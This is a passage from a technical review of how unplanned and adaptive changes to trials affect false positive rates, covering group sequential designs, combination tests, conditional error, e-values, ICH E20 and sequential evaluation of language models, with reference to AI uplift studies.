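Each choice multiplies the number of possible analyses, so the combined false-positive rate climbs quickly. Even with a stricter cut-off of 0.01, the last figure is 21.5%, more than twenty times the nominal 1%. The simulation models a researcher who tries every option and reports whatever is significant, but it doesn't estimate how many researchers do this.

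Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how easily such choices can support a false claim. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than the others (p = 0.040).

### Changing the sample size after seeing the results by arm

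A team that sees early results by arm can also work out how many more participants would give it the best chance of a significant result. Proschan and Hunsberger (1995) calculated the most this can raise the type 1 error rate in a one-sided comparison of two equal arms with normally distributed results and a known variance. Graf, Bauer and colleagues (2014) report in *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials* that, in this worst case, a nominal rate of 5% becomes 11.5% and a nominal 2.5% becomes 6.2%.

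To see why, suppose a trial of a useless treatment plans two halves of equal size. The chance that it ends in a false positive depends on the first half:

| One-sided p-value halfway | False positive chance under the plan | Worst-case change | False positive chance after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 27% | Stop at once | 100% |
| 0.067 | 20% | Recruit only a fifth of the second half | 25% |
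| 0.84 | Under 0.1% | Recruit a vast number of extra people | Nearly 5% |

Under the plan, these chances average 5% over all possible first halves, because lucky starts often fade and bad starts almost never recover. The worst-case strategy preserves the lucky starts and swamps the bad ones with new data. In general, the maximum rate is

α + e^(−z²/2) / 4

where α is the nominal rate and z is the value the test statistic must exceed, 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. Stopping whenever the first half is significant accounts for 5 points of the 11.5. Half of all useless trials start with a trend in the wrong direction, and giving them what amounts to a fresh 5% test adds 2.5 points. The other 4 come from adjusting the sample size after promising but non-significant starts.

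If the team can also change the share of participants in each arm, the maximum error rate rises to 18.7%, according to Graf and colleagues. To reach it, the team would have to know the average result that both arms share when the treatment does nothing. These figures are upper limits, and a real team is unlikely to follow the worst-case rule exactly.

Enlarging a trial can lower the false positive rate. In the second row of the table, doubling the planned second half would reduce it from 20% to 17%, because the extra data dilute a lucky start. Broberg (2013), in *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size does not inflate*, derives how promising the early result must be for an increase not to raise the false positive rate. In one example, researchers consider adding 40 people to a planned 110 after the first 55. The addition does not raise the rate if the chance of final success,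 assuming the current trend is real, is at least 43%.

### Whether blinded changes are safe

All these strategies depend on knowing how the arms compare. In *Changes to aspects of ongoing randomised controlled trials with fixed designs*, Coskinas, Simes and colleagues (2020) tested whether a team without that knowledge can change its decision rule freely. Their data came from a trial that had randomly assigned 9,014 patients with heart disease to the statin pravastatin or a placebo. They used the trial's records to build 100,000 simulated trials in which the drug had no effect and 100,000 in which it cut the rate of death from coronary heart disease by 15%.

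Combining three outcomes, three rules for excluding patients and eight sets of statistical adjustments gave 72 defensible ways to analyse each simulated trial. To represent changes made without knowledge of the arms, the simulation replaced the original analysis with a random alternative half the time. To represent changes made with that knowledge, it picked either the analysis with the smallest p-value or the one most favourable to the drug.

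| | Random switching | Picking by result |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, smallest p-value picked | 5.0% | 23.0% |
| Bias in a real effect, outcome fixed, most favourable analysis picked | None | 20% |
| Bias in a real effect, outcome free, most favourable analysis picked | None | 61% |

With a bias of 61%, a true average risk reduction of about 12% would appear as about 18%. The freedom to change the outcome distorted the results most, although Coskinas and colleagues warn that this ranking may be specific to the statin data.

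The 5.0% is weaker evidence for blinding than it looks, because each of the 72 analyses has a 5% false positive rate by itself, so choosing among them at random must also give 5%. Real teams change their plans in response to what they have seen, such as few people passing or one measure being unreliable. Coskinas and colleagues say they did not study changes prompted by a trial's own data. Their simulation shows that a change unrelated to the results in each arm does not raise the false positive rate, but it does not show whether pooled data can reveal those results.

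*Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind* (Posch and Proschan, 2012) shows that pooled data can reveal which outcome favours a treatment. In its example, an investigator in an AIDS drug trial looks at three pooled measures: deaths, serious illnesses and the level of the drug in each patient's blood. The blood level shows who is taking the drug, so the investigator can work out which of the other two outcomes favours it and make that one primary. In an uplift trial, the style of participants' written notes could reveal their arms in the same way. Even with only summary figures for the whole AIDS trial, the investigator could compare each outcome's correlation with blood level to see which outcome shows the larger difference.

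One remedy is a permutation test. The analyst leaves every participant's result as it is, reassigns the arm labels at random many times, and counts how often the reshuffled gap between the arms is at least as large as the real one. If the treatment affected nothing the team looked at, the labels are unrelated to the pooled data, so decisions based on those data cannot favour either arm, and the test keeps its false positive rate whatever the team changed.

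This applies to changing a success threshold. Posch and Proschan use a real diet trial, but suppose that its outcome was a rise in blood pressure of at least 10 mmHg and that too few participants had such a rise for any result to be significant. The investigators could lower the threshold to 5 mmHg after seeing the pooled data, and a permutation test on the new outcome would still be valid. In the first invented biology trial, lowering the threshold from four steps to three while blinded would be valid for the same reason. But a test of a model alone has no arms to conceal, so anyone who has seen the overall score has seen the result.

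The permutation test has limits, which Posch and Proschan set out:

- A significant result shows only that the treatment affected at least one of the measures the team examined. For the investigator who looked at blood levels, that conclusion is worthless.
- A choice between exactly two outcomes is safe if no data are missing. If the treatment affects only one of them, a false positive requires a significant result on the other, which happens at most 5% of the time. With three or more measures this protection can fail, and the amount of missing data counts as a measure.
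- Knowing how many participants each arm has at the time of the change can reveal early results in a small trial. The analyst can correct for this by reshuffling labels separately before and after the change.
- The estimated effect may still be biased. A valid p-value therefore doesn't settle whether a gain has reached a threshold such as 15 points.

Changing the sample size can also raise the type I error rate, even when the team is blinded to treatment assignment. Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr (2015), in *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment*, consider a team that sees pooled data on a main outcome, which the treatment does not affect, and on a second measure, which it does. In the worst case, the second measure identifies the arms so well that a one-sided type I error rate of 2.5% rises to 6.2%, the same as with no blinding.

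Żebrowska and colleagues base their example on a trial of fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug that sharply lowers the number of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. With 800 patients planned and an interim look at the data after 400, the false positive rate could reach between 5.4% and 5.9%. Limiting the second stage to between 200 and 1,600 patients would hold it to about 3.6%. They do not object to the common practice of recalculating sample size from the pooled variance or event rate, but they say it is safe only when the team follows a binding formula chosen in advance, not when it makes whatever changes it later finds reasonable.

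Even when a formula sets the sample size, the false positive rate can rise in a trial that aims to show two arms are equivalent. This rate is the chance of declaring equivalence when the true difference lies at the limit of what counts as equivalent. In a numerical example, *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (2019) applies a rule that ends the trial if the pooled results vary little and otherwise recruits so many more people that the first stage hardly affects the result. The false positive rate rises modestly, from 5% to 6.0%. Pooled results vary more when the arms are further apart, so low variation makes it more likely that the observed difference is small. The rule therefore stops the trial when a false claim of equivalence is more likely.

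### Rubin's objection

Mark Rubin, a psychologist at Durham University, argues that unplanned analyses do not usually inflate the error rates for the claims researchers report. Rubin (2023), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, applies the argument to selective reporting, optional stopping and several related practices. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, illustrates it with a researcher who tests 20 null hypotheses, gets a significant result only on the thirteenth and reports only that result.

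If 20 independent tests each use a 5% threshold and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Rubin replies that this is the error rate for claiming that at least one of the 20 null hypotheses is false, whereas the researcher claims only that the thirteenth is false. That hypothesis was tested only once, so Rubin puts the error rate at 5%.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose idea of severity Lakens uses to judge deviations from a plan, takes the opposing view. She holds that the search is part of the test, and that a search that finds something to report 64% of the time when no effect exists has little capacity to expose a false claim.

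Both calculations are correct, and which one matters depends on the decision. If a company will add safeguards when any of 20 measures shows uplift, a model that provides no uplift will trigger them 64% of the time, even if each measure is reliable on its own. Rubin's figure applies if the company always intended to act only on the thirteenth measure and ran the others out of curiosity. Rubin's argument seems weakest for repeated looks at the data, where every test concerns the same null hypothesis and each look is another chance to reject it wrongly.

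Rubin accepts that hiding null results can mislead people about the broader scientific claim, but argues that readers can work out an error rate from the inference a researcher reports, without a pre-registration. Mayo holds that readers need to know what else the researcher tried, and a dated plan is one of the few ways to find out. If a developer lowered its pass mark to 8, Rubin's approach would give an error rate of 10.2%, the rate for the rule as reported. Under Mayo's approach, readers would need to know whether the developer would also have accepted a 7.

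### Bayesian evidence and the stopping rule

Many Bayesian statisticians object to error rates as a measure of evidence. They compare hypotheses using a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If a model solves 8 of 20 tasks, the data are about twice as probable under a true success rate of 50% as under one of 25%. A score of 9 raises the ratio to about 6, and a score of 7 lowers it to about 0.7, which slightly favours 25%.

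This calculation doesn't use the pass mark, so moving the mark can't change the evidence. The stopping rule doesn't matter either, so the ratio for 8 correct answers in 20 is the same whether the developer planned to run 20 tasks or to stop at the eighth correct answer.

A likelihood ratio can also limit false positives. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* cites a classic result that if researchers reject the null hypothesis only when the ratio against it is at least 1/α, the chance that they ever reject it wrongly is at most α, however often they check the data. When the null hypothesis is true, the ratio averages 1 at every check, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This test is stricter than the original rule, because the model would have to solve 11 of the 20 tasks, instead of 9, to reach a ratio of 20. A threshold of 3 would be more lenient, but it would cap the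 false positive rate only at a third.

The statisticians Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald argue that Bayesians cannot always ignore the stopping rule. In practice, a hypothesis rarely specifies an exact success rate such as 50%. To test whether the rate is above 25%, an analyst has to spread probability over all the higher rates, using a prior distribution. If the prior reflects what the analyst believed beforehand, the stopping rule can still be ignored. But many analysts use default priors chosen by convention, and some of these depend on the design, so the stopping rule affects the conclusion through the prior. For example, the Jeffreys prior, a common default for a success rate, takes one form when the number of tasks is fixed and another when testing continues until a fixed number of successes.

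The Bayesian argument also depends on the analyst using all the relevant data. A likelihood ratio calculated from only the better of two outcomes overstates the evidence, just as a selected p-value does.

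## Study designs that allow changes without losing error control

A team can check its results early, or redesign the rest of a study after seeing them, and still keep its false positive rate at 5%. To do this, it must fix some other part of the analysis beforehand and leave it unchanged. Statisticians developed most of the methods for doing this in drug trials.

### Group sequential designs and alpha spending

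A group sequential design sets out several looks at the results by arm. The threshold at most looks is stricter than 0.05, so that the chance of a false positive across all of them stays at about 5%. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares three well-known rules for five equally spaced looks with two-sided tests. The p-value needed to stop and declare an effect is roughly:

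| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Pocock's rule makes early stopping easiest, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule keeps the significance threshold for the final test close to the usual 5%. Peto's rule leaves that threshold at 5%, so the earlier tests raise the overall false-positive rate slightly above 5%.

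Repeated looks at the data require a larger maximum sample to keep the same power. With five looks, the first invented trial would have to plan for about 370 people instead of 300 under Pocock's rule, but only about 308 under O'Brien–Fleming. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a myeloma trial, found a similar contrast with two interim looks, with 838 patients for a Pocock-type plan and 702 for an O'Brien–Fleming-type plan. At the second look, the estimated effects were almost the same under both plans, but the Pocock-type plan would have stopped the trial as unpromising and the O'Brien–Fleming-type plan would have continued it.

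These thresholds assume a fixed schedule. An alpha-spending function removes that requirement by stating how much of the 5% the team may have used up once a fraction t of the data is in. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* describes two common choices, which for an overall rate α are:

- Pocock type: α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(z/√t), where Φ is the normal cumulative probability and z is 1.96 when α is 5%

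Halfway through a trial, the first function has released a 3.1% chance of a false positive and the second 0.6%. If the monitoring committee meets at 40% of the data instead of 50%, the statistician calculates the threshold from the same function. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* confirms that a team may change the number and timing of looks during a trial if it specified the function beforehand. Error control is guaranteed only if nobody schedules a look because the results by arm are close to significant.

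Trials may also stop for futility, when success has become unlikely. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft ICH guideline, recommends non-binding futility rules, which the monitoring committee may overrule without raising the false positive rate. In an uplift trial, however, stopping for futility could lead the company to clear the model, so the team should calculate the whole design's power with the futility rule included.

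Early stopping also exaggerates effects. Suppose the first invented trial had one interim look, halfway through with 75 people per arm, and an O'Brien–Fleming p-value threshold of 0.0052. If 20% of people passed without the model, the trial could stop early for success only if the observed gain was at least about 21 points. Even if the true gain was 12 points, every trial that stopped there would report a gain well above the company's 15-point threshold.

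A group sequential design lets a team use the results so far to decide when to stop, but not to decide whom to recruit or how many more people to add. Those changes need a different analysis.

### Combining the p-values of two stages

In 1994, Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne proposed a two-stage analysis that allows researchers to change a study partway through without losing error control. Before the study begins, the researchers choose a formula for combining the p-values from the two stages. After the first stage, they may look at all the data, including results by arm, and redesign the second. They then calculate a p-value from the new participants alone and use the formula to combine it with the first-stage p-value.

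The formula can be Fisher's product, described earlier, with its cut-off of 0.0087. That cut-off, c, comes from a short calculation. If the treatment does nothing, the first p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability c it is already at or below c, and the product must then be small enough whatever happens next. Otherwise the second p-value has to be at most c divided by the first. Averaging over all possible first stages gives a total false positive rate of

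c × (1 − ln c)

which equals 5% when c is about 0.0087.

Researchers can use first-stage results to design the second stage because a valid p-value behaves the same way under the null hypothesis whatever the sample size or test. If the treatment does nothing, a second stage with 40 people and one with 4,000 both have a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) states the exact condition: under the null hypothesis, given the first p-value, the chance that the second is at most u must be no more than u. The team must choose the second stage's design and test before seeing any of its data.

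A weak first-stage result makes the second stage harder to pass. If the first p-value is 0.10, the second must be at most 0.087, but if the first is 0.50, the second must be at most 0.017. The team can improve its chances of early success by committing to stop whenever the first p-value exceeds 0.5. It may then declare an effect after the first stage at 0.023 instead of 0.0087. Unlike the futility rules that E20 recommends, this commitment is binding, and breaking it would raise the error rate above 5%.

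Many trials use an inverse normal combination instead. The statistician converts each p-value to a z-score, multiplies it by a weight and adds the two:

z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

If the treatment does nothing and the weights do not change, this sum follows a standard normal distribution regardless of the second stage's size. *Early versus late initiation of renal replacement therapy in critically ill patients*, the protocol for a trial of when to start dialysis, gives both stages a weight of √½. Its investigators planned one interim analysis at a threshold of 0.0052 and a final one at 0.048, and could recalculate the required number of deaths between the two.

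Fixed weights waste some information when the stages end up unequal. Suppose a team plans 75 people per arm in each stage and then enlarges the second to 225. Each second-stage participant then counts about 58% as much as a first-stage one, and the trial recruits 300 people per arm but has the power of an ordinary trial with 280. Broberg notes that critics accuse adaptive designs of violating statistical principles and of being less efficient than group sequential designs. The loss in this example is fairly small, and the team can choose any second-stage size for any reason. E20 recommends fixed weights because the false positive rate then does not depend on following the planned rule for changing the sample size.

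### Conditional error and unplanned changes

Combination tests work only if the trial was planned in two stages. Müller and Schäfer's conditional error principle can also be applied to an ordinary trial that ran into problems after it began.

At the time of the change, the statistician calculates the conditional error, which is the chance, given the data so far, that the original trial would end in a significant result if the treatment had no effect. The team may then replace the rest of the trial with any design whose chance of a false positive is no higher than the conditional error.

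Take a one-sided 5% test that is halfway through, with a z-score of 1.0. The final z-score will be the sum of the two halves' scores divided by √2, and it must reach 1.645. The second half therefore needs a score of at least √2 × 1.645 − 1.0, or 1.326. A useless treatment produces a score that high 9.2% of the time, so the team may test the redesigned second half, on its own, at a level of 9.2%. Other starting points give other levels:

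| z-score halfway | Level for the redesigned second half |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.04% |
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1.0 | 9.2% |
| 1.5 | 20% |
| 2.0 | 37% |

These levels average 5% across all the first halves that a useless treatment could produce. The worst-case strategy described earlier raised the false positive rate because, after a poor start, it replaced the tiny remaining chance of a false positive with the 5% chance of a new test. Under the conditional error principle, the team can change everything about the second half except the chance of a false positive that remains after the first half.

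Suppose the team with z = 1.0 finds that one of its tasks depends on a faulty reagent. It can replace the task and choose a new sample size. If it tests the second half alone at the 9.2% level, it needs about 81 people per arm for 80% power to detect a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 35%.

The team may make the change in response to the trial's data. *Adaptive graph-based multiple testing procedures* confirms that the reasons can be internal or external to the trial and that the team need not have scheduled the interim analysis in advance. If the team changes nothing, it runs its original test and loses no power.

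The team does need a complete original plan, because the conditional error can't be calculated if the protocol never named the test or the final sample size. The calculation can also fail when a trial has several outcomes, because it may require knowing how strongly they are correlated. *Adaptive graph-based multiple testing procedures* avoids this problem by calculating a separate conditional error for each outcome. The sum of these errors is a significance level at which the team can safely test the hypothesis that the treatment affects none of the outcomes.

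### Narrowing eligibility by a stated rule

In adaptive enrichment, a trial starts with a broad population and may later restrict recruitment to the subgroup that seems to benefit. The protocol specifies the candidate subgroups and the rule for choosing between them. The analysis has to account for that choice.

*Optimizing subgroup selection in two‐stage adaptive enrichment and umbrella designs* uses closed testing. To claim an effect in one subgroup, the investigators must reject both the null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect in that subgroup and the null hypothesis that it has no effect in any subgroup. The paper tests these hypotheses with conditional error rates, but a product of p-values also works and is easier to follow.

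Suppose a version of the biology trial recruits complete novices and students with a year of university biology. Under the protocol, the second stage will recruit only the group with the stronger early result. In the first stage, the one-sided p-values are 0.40 for novices and 0.03 for students, so the team continues with students alone and gets a p-value of 0.04 in the second stage.

For the hypothesis about students, the product is 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012. For the hypothesis about both groups, the team first doubles the smaller first-stage p-value because it had two groups to choose from, which gives 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.0024. Both products are below 0.0087, so the team can claim that the model helps students. If the second p-value had been 0.16, the products would have been 0.0048 and 0.0096. Only the first is below 0.0087, so the team could claim nothing.

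The trial also collects very little data on the novices. Their p-value of 0.40 comes from a small first stage, so the company can't use it to clear the model for them. E20 raises a similar problem for trials that keep the broad population, and says the protocol should specify what result in the less promising group would justify a claim about everyone.

Choosing the better group also inflates the estimated effect. If each group has about 37 people per arm at the interim look and the model raises the pass rate from 20% to 35% in both, the group that looks better will show an average gain of about 21 points instead of the true 15. Including second-stage data reduces this bias but does not remove it. Under E20, sponsors should evaluate the bias beforehand and consider adjusted estimates.

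Enrichment narrows a trial's entry rule, but the team in the first invented trial widened theirs. The same tests could have covered the wider group if the team had listed it as a candidate in the protocol.

### E-values and anytime-valid tests

The methods above divide a study into a few stages. Anytime-valid tests let researchers analyze the data after every result, without a schedule or a maximum sample size. They use e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio from the previous section is one example.

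An e-value can be read as winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. For the model that faces four-option questions, the null hypothesis is that it solves 25% of them by guessing. The team starts with a stake of 1, which doubles with each correct answer and falls to two-thirds of its current value with each wrong one. If the model is guessing, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × ⅔ = 1, so the team should not expect to gain. If the model can solve half the questions, the average multiplier is 1.33.

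The team rejects the null hypothesis if the stake ever reaches 20. As with the likelihood ratios described earlier, this happens at most 5% of the time when the model is guessing. The general result, Ville's inequality, holds because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average. If more than 1 gambler in 20 reached 20 and stopped there, their stakes alone would bring the average final stake above 1.

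The proof requires only that each bet be fair when the team places it, so between bets the team can add questions, stop, resume a month later, or switch to questions with five options. A model that guesses would get 20% of the five-option questions right, so the multipliers become 2.5 for a correct answer and 0.625 for a wrong one, which again average 1. But the team must choose the next question and its multipliers before it sees the answer.

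Anytime validity costs power. With 20 four-option questions, the exact figures are:

| Rule | False positive rate | Power if the model solves 50% | Average questions used if it solves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 correct out of 20 | 4.1% | 75% | 20 |
| Stake reaches 20 | 2.1% | 56% | 15.4 |
| Stake reaches 11 | 4.6% | 69% | 13.5 |

The second rule uses less than half of its permitted 5% error rate because it also guards against looks the team might take after question 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to recover some of the lost power. If the team commits to a maximum number of observations, it can lower the threshold and still stop early, as in the third row. If it then continues past question 20, it may lose the guarantee.

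*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) compares the power of an e-value test with that of standard designs in simulated trials where a treatment raised the success rate from 30% to 45%. Each trial had up to 200 people per arm and 20 looks at the data, with a one-sided false positive rate of at most 2.5%. The e-value test paired each treated person with a control. The e-value grew by about 31% when only the treated person succeeded, shrank by about 31% when only the control did, and otherwise stayed the same. This test had 72.3% power, compared with 86.1% for an O'Brien–Fleming-type group sequential design and about 88% for a single fixed test.

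The difference in power between the e-value test and the group sequential design depends on the size of the effect. For a rise from 30% to 40%, the e-value test had 29% power and the group sequential design had 53%. For a rise from 10% to 30%, both had more than 98% power. The e-value test's power also depends on the size of the bet. In the main example, it fell from 72% to 12% when Sokolova and Sokolov cut the bet to about a third of the best value.

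Early stopping may not make up for the e-value design's loss of power. When the treatment worked, the e-value trials used an average of 139 people per arm, but a fixed trial with the same 72% power would need only about 132. The group sequential trials used about 140 on average, while a fixed trial with the same power as those would need about 188. The group sequential design is clearly better in this example if a team can commit to a schedule, but teams often can't, which is the reason to use e-values.

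Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses when the team looks at the data after every pair of participants, with power falling to 10% for the group sequential design and rising to 75% for e-values. The 10% figure is doubtful because the group sequential rule seems to have been miscalibrated. Its false positive rate in that simulation was 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%, and under standard theory, a correctly calibrated rule would have about 86% power.

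For safety evaluations, the reverse test, ruling out a large gain, is more relevant. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a treatment with a true gain of 3 points and up to 300 people per arm. An e-value test at a 10% error level ruled out a gain of 10 points 53.5% of the time. A single fixed test at the same level would do so about 71% of the time.

### How the methods are related

Brannath and Fischer prove that adaptive designs and e-value tests are formally equivalent. In the example with a halfway z-score of 1.0, the first half gives an e-value of 0.092/0.05, or about 1.85. If the redesigned second half is significant at the 9.2% level, it gives an e-value of 1/0.092, or about 10.8, and the product of the two is exactly 1/0.05, or 20. If the second half is not significant, its e-value is 0, and so is the product.

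In an adaptive design, the team therefore bets its whole stake on the last stage. The design uses its full 5% and has more power as a result, but the team can't continue after a narrow miss. In an e-value test, the team usually holds back part of its stake. If it finishes with 12, it has not reached 20, but it can report the 12, and it or another team can later multiply that by the e-value from new data.

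E-values also allow limited changes to the statistical threshold itself after seeing the data. A stake of 12 would have been enough for a test at a level of 1/12, or 8.3%. Brannath and Fischer explain that a team may choose such a level afterwards under a modified guarantee. If each false positive counts as a loss of 1 divided by the chosen level (a loss of 20 at 5%, or 12 at 8.3%), the average loss is at most 1. This does not guarantee that at most 8.3% of useless treatments will pass. Ordinary p-values do not provide even the modified guarantee.

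### A significant result does not identify the group

As with Fisher's test, if the participants or tasks change partway through, a significant result from any of these methods shows only that there was an effect under the old conditions, the new ones or both.

Suppose a model's results on the first version of a task suite give an e-value of 60. The team then rewrites the tasks, and the results on the new version give an e-value of 0.5. The product is 30, which passes the threshold of 20 even though the results on the new tasks slightly favour guessing. If the company plans to use the new suite from then on, the significant result provides almost no information about what those tasks measure. Sokolova and Sokolov similarly warn about multiplying e-values across studies, because changing the population or outcome usually changes the claim under test.

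Closed testing deals with this when the protocol names the groups in advance, as in adaptive enrichment. Otherwise, the team can at least report each period separately. E20 tells sponsors interpreting a trial to consider differences between the stages' results and any change in the kind of people who enrolled. But a study large enough to find an overall effect may have little chance of detecting a difference between its two halves, as the second invented trial showed.

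To apply its 15-point threshold, the company in the first invented trial would also need an estimate of the gain among novices, with a confidence interval that accounts for the design.

### Where regulators stand

The US Food and Drug Administration published its guidance on adaptive designs for drugs and biologics in 2019. According to Sokolova and Sokolov, its main requirements are to control the false positive rate with methods chosen in advance and to protect the trial's integrity. The guidance does not mention e-values, and Sokolova and Sokolov expect that reviewers may not know them.

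ICH's E20 guideline is probably still a draft. ICH endorsed the draft for consultation on 25 June 2025, and FDA issued it in September 2025 as a draft not for implementation. It does not replace existing regional guidance. E20 was not among the guidelines adopted at ICH's June 2026 assembly (Eglovitch, 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*). ICH met again on 17 and 18 November 2026, and the notice of that meeting on GMP Publishing's news page *ICH* mentions a final guideline on drug stability but not E20.

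E20 covers only changes that the protocol sets out before the trial starts, so it excludes unplanned changes, even those a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected interim results. The conditional error principle can keep the false positive rate at 5% after an unplanned change, but a sponsor that relies on it can't cite E20 in support.

The draft also asks for a clear and compelling justification for any adaptive design. Drug companies and industry groups objected that this requires more work than a conventional trial does, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*.

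Much of the draft E20 is about who may see results by arm during a trial. An independent committee should review these results and tell the sponsor only what to do next. Even that recommendation can reveal information. If the new sample size depends on the estimated effect, anyone who knows the formula can calculate the effect from the sample size. The draft suggests allowing only a few possible sample sizes, so that each one fits a wide range of results. It says secrecy is especially important in trials where participants know their arm, as they do in uplift trials, and recommends that even in these trials the sponsor not see running totals by arm.

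### Sequential tests of language models

Sequential methods suit tests of models alone well, because each answer arrives within seconds and costs money. In the example with four-option questions, a model that solves 75% of them brings the stake to 20 after about 8 questions on average, so the team saves about 60% of a 20-question test. The saving falls to 23% for a model that solves half of them, and to almost nothing for one that guesses.

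Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, address the more common task of estimating a model's average score on a large benchmark without asking every question. They build a confidence sequence, a range recalculated after every answer that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true score at all times. The method runs a separate bet against every possible score and keeps the scores whose bets have not yet grown to 20 times their starting stake. An evaluator can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough, whereas an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of questions was chosen beforehand.

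The evaluator may also choose each question based on earlier answers. Hsu and Shekhar use the records of older models to predict which questions will be most informative. If the predictions are wrong, the range stays valid but narrows more slowly. The same happens if the selection rule almost never picks certain questions, because the bets then have to be small. In Hsu and Shekhar's experiments, picking questions at random sometimes worked better than the more elaborate rules, so an evaluator shouldn't count on elaborate rules to reduce the number of questions further.

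The range is for the average over a fixed set of questions. If an evaluator deletes faulty questions partway through, the average being estimated changes, and the earlier bets were on a different score.

Multiplying e-values also requires each bet to be fair given the answers so far, and related questions can break this condition. Suppose 20 four-option questions come in four groups of five, and a guessing model that gets one question in a group right gets them all right. If the stake starts at 1 and doubles with each correct answer, the model has a 25% chance of reaching 32 after the first group. The false positive rate would then be at least 25% instead of 5%. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models that process images understand financial price charts, avoids this problem by scoring each independent market episode as a whole and betting once per episode. With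 this method, the 20 questions above would allow only four bets, and even a model that got everything right would raise the stake only to 16.

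## How often protocols change and whether the change is disclosed

Changing a study safely depends on having a complete original plan and an accurate record of what changed. Auditors have checked these records for thousands of studies, either by counting amendments or by comparing a registered plan with the published paper. Most of these audits cover medicine, and a few cover psychology. No such audit appears to have been published for AI evaluations.

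### Amendments to medical trials

The best-known counts come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group that collects data from drug companies and the contractors that run their trials. Its researchers count substantial amendments, meaning changes to the whole trial that need approval from an ethics board or a regulator. Applied Clinical Trials' *Acknowledging Cycle Time Impact from Protocol Amendments* (2016) describes one of their studies, and Getz, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact*, report a later one:

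| | Study of 2015 | Study of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols examined | 836 | 950 |
| Protocols with at least one amendment | 57% | 76% |
| Average amendments per protocol | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Amendments judged at least somewhat avoidable | 45% | 23% |

In the earlier study, 53% of substantial amendments revised the eligibility criteria or the demographic description of participants, 27% changed endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures) and 35% dealt with typographical errors. These percentages overlap because one amendment can make several changes. Cole and Thurmond (2026), in *Navigating Protocol Amendments*, still take their overall rates from the later Tufts study, but they give a much lower figure for eligibility, 16% of amendments, from a 2011 article. That figure may be a share of all individual changes rather than of amendments, which would make it lower.

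The fall in avoidable amendments is hard to interpret because the companies in the earlier study graded their own amendments and may have preferred to call them unavoidable. The later study also covered the COVID-19 pandemic, when protocols had significantly more amendments. The avoidable amendments in the earlier study included fixes for design flaws, errors in the text and unworkable entry rules, some of which a pilot might have caught.

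Getz and colleagues also found that the sites in a trial work under different versions of the protocol for an average of 215 days. This complicates any analysis that stratifies by period. When sites adopt a new entry rule at different times, a participant's enrolment date does not show which rule that person met, so the trial has to record the protocol version for each participant.

### How AMEND++ detects a change of eligibility

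The Tufts data are private, but trial registries keep public version histories. *AMEND++* (Das, Beigi and colleagues, 2026) collected the histories of 161,970 drug trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Its counts add up to 60,703 trials, or 37%, that changed their eligibility criteria after the first version. Among those trials, the median number of changes was two.

Some of these changes affected only the wording, so two protocol experts compared the first and last versions of the criteria for 6,067 trials. They counted a change if it added a criterion, removed one, or altered who could take part, for example by moving a numerical limit. Of the roughly 3,000 trials in this group marked as amended in the registry data, the experts found no substantive change in 230. For another 58,574 trials, a language model checked separately for added, removed and modified criteria, and a trial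 counted as amended if it had any of the three. On the trials the experts had reviewed, this method's results matched theirs 99.3% of the time. In the cleaned dataset, the criteria had changed in 36% of trials.

These labels miss any change that investigators later reversed. A trial is also labelled unamended if the registry shows no change. Das and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, but registries are often out of date, as the next audit shows.

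*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) found eligibility changes in 49,369 of 567,815 registered studies, or about 9%, a much lower rate than in AMEND++. Its set includes observational studies and trials of treatments other than drugs, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the set should also contain nearly all the trials in AMEND++ and yet has fewer amended studies in total. The filter also lowered the count, because it discarded revisions that left the text more than 80% similar. It could discard a revision that raised an upper age limit from 65 to 75, although that would change who can enter.

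### What trial reports and registries disclose

Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, read the final report, latest protocol and registry entry for 100 trials paid for by the UK's public funder of health research. Ninety of the trials had changed their methods, and the reviewers counted 846 changes in all. They then checked where each change appeared:

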